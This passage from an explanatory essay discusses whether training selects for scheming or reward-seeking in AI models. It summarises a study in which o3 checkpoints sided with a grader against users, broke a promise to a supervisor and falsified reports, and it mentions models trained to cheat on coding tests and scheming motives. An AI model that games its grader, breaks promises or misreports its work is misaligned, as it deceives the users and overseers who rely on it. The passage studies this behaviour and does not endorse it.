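Counting settings does not always favour the intended behaviour. Suppose lights A and B always matched in training. The rules for A and B then fit equally well, and each describes the robot's behaviour in 65 of the 144 settings that fit, or 45 per cent. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level coincided in the same way. If the developers add one training pattern with A on and B off, the right behaviour's share of the settings rises to 90 per cent, while its share of the functions rises only from 6 to 12.5 per cent. Similarly, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels in their CoinRun experiment,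 the agent became much less likely to ignore it.

Real training doesn't draw settings at random either. Suppose the robot starts with a random list, and training corrects its mistakes one entry at a time. Training never changes the entries for the four unseen patterns, so the robot gets them all right only one time in 16. If the robot starts with the right rule, training has nothing to correct and the robot is always right. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how the starting point affects reinforcement learning, where strategies that are common at the start tend to become more common.

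Counting possible outcomes therefore supports a forecast only if someone shows that training produces them about equally often, or weights them by how likely training is to produce each one. Without that, Carlsmith's observation that many goals would lead a model to scheme shows only that scheming is possible.

### Models that try to please their grader

Researchers can also measure what training does to a particular model. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a language model's answers. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call the second *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the study, gives the example of a user who asked a model for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded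 even numbers, and the model answered 4.

When the grader rewards what people want, a reward-seeker and a model that follows people's wishes can behave identically and earn the same reward. Good performance in training therefore doesn't require reward-seeking, and an observer can't tell the two models apart by watching them succeed.

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If the model's style follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is reward-seeking. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't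 just imitate behaviour described in them.

The study needed two parties with opposite wishes. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model might copy a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

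The researchers applied the method to four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and the law. They changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed in the other two.

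They then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The gap also grew in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report. However, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, which complicates the comparison. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect regardless of how the documents described the grader.

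They checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

These results show that reward-seeking is possible in a capable model, and that one large training run favoured it. They don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the tendency to develop, but the result still counts against the claim that any amount of this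 training turns a model into a reward-seeker.

The study comes close to finding reward-seeking in the mechanical sense, because the researchers changed a belief and observed how behaviour changed, but they didn't locate the belief inside the model. They cite a study of Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So this model relied on the representation, but another model might earn the same reward without one.

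The method also doesn't distinguish scheming from other motivations. A schemer that wanted to please its grader to gain power later and a model that simply valued a high score would both respond to the invented documents. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply about as well to several similar motivations. An argument that training favours rewarded behaviour therefore doesn't establish which of these motivations a model will have.

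### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because it works under almost any grader. Teun van der Weij and colleagues account for such effects quantitatively in Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework Apollo Research published in December 2026. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

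A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has a trick that works only there, and a general strategy works everywhere. Each trick starts with a weight of 0.1, and the general strategy starts at 0.0001. Each round of training takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of whatever works there by 1.01. The developers can run 1,000 rounds, which they divide equally among the environments.

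| Environments | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,096 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

With one environment, the trick keeps its initial advantage of 1,000 to 1. With four, each trick gets only 250 rounds of reinforcement, while the general strategy gets all 1,000 and overtakes it. The benefit of variety is limited in this example, because 1,000 rounds can't overcome an initial disadvantage of more than about 21,000 to 1.

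*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a more detailed toy model, reports a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary between the conditions where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

These models support the claim that varied training favours reward-seeking under stated conditions, but not the claim that success requires it. In the example above, the tricks work just as well as the general strategy, so a system that uses them all can have a regret of zero. The general strategy spreads because training reinforces it more often. It does earn the reward, whereas the hitchhiking traits that Soubki and colleagues studied can spread merely because they correlate with good answers.

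Varied training also makes a system more likely to become competent at a wide range of goals, which is the premise of the world-model theorems. A developer who broadens training might therefore produce a system that encodes a world model because success requires one, and seeks reward because training happened to favour reward-seeking. If the developer then changed the training method, only the world model would be certain to appear in every system that performed equally well.

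### Networks that end up alike

Many networks can also share a feature even if nobody has proved that success requires it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

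Huh and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then checked how many of the ten neighbours matched. About 1 per cent would match by chance. The share was higher for better language models and reached about 16 per cent. The researchers left open whether 16 per cent is high, with noise accounting for the rest, or low.

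One of their explanations resembles a claim of necessity. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do many tasks have less room to differ. Their other explanations describe tendencies. Larger networks are better at finding a shared solution, and training tends to produce simple ones. The first explanation alone doesn't guarantee convergence, since even agents that satisfy Nayebi's theorem on matching memories can store the same facts in completely different codes.

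Later tests gave mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) found a way to translate one model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pieces of text, into another's without seeing the same text in both. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct embeddings, where 1 means two lists point in the same direction. This would be very hard to achieve if the two sets of embeddings didn't have a similar overall shape. But text models are often trained on similar data, which may account for much of the resemblance.

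Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common measures of similarity between networks tend to rise as the networks get larger, even without a real match. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

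Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) provide a counterexample to the claim that the same behaviour requires the same representation. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. People had bred some of the networks on a website by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and the researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The outputs were practically identical, but the internal representations were very different. Changing a single parameter in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture with no such clear meaning.

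Drawing one picture is a very narrow task, so this example doesn't refute Huh and colleagues' suggestion that a wide range of tasks leaves less room for representations to differ. It does show that networks that perform equally well can have different representations because different processes produced them. If a developer has a probe that finds some fact inside one language model, the evidence for convergence is a reason to try the same approach on another model with similar training, but the developer would have to test it again on a model produced by a different kind of process, however well that model performed.
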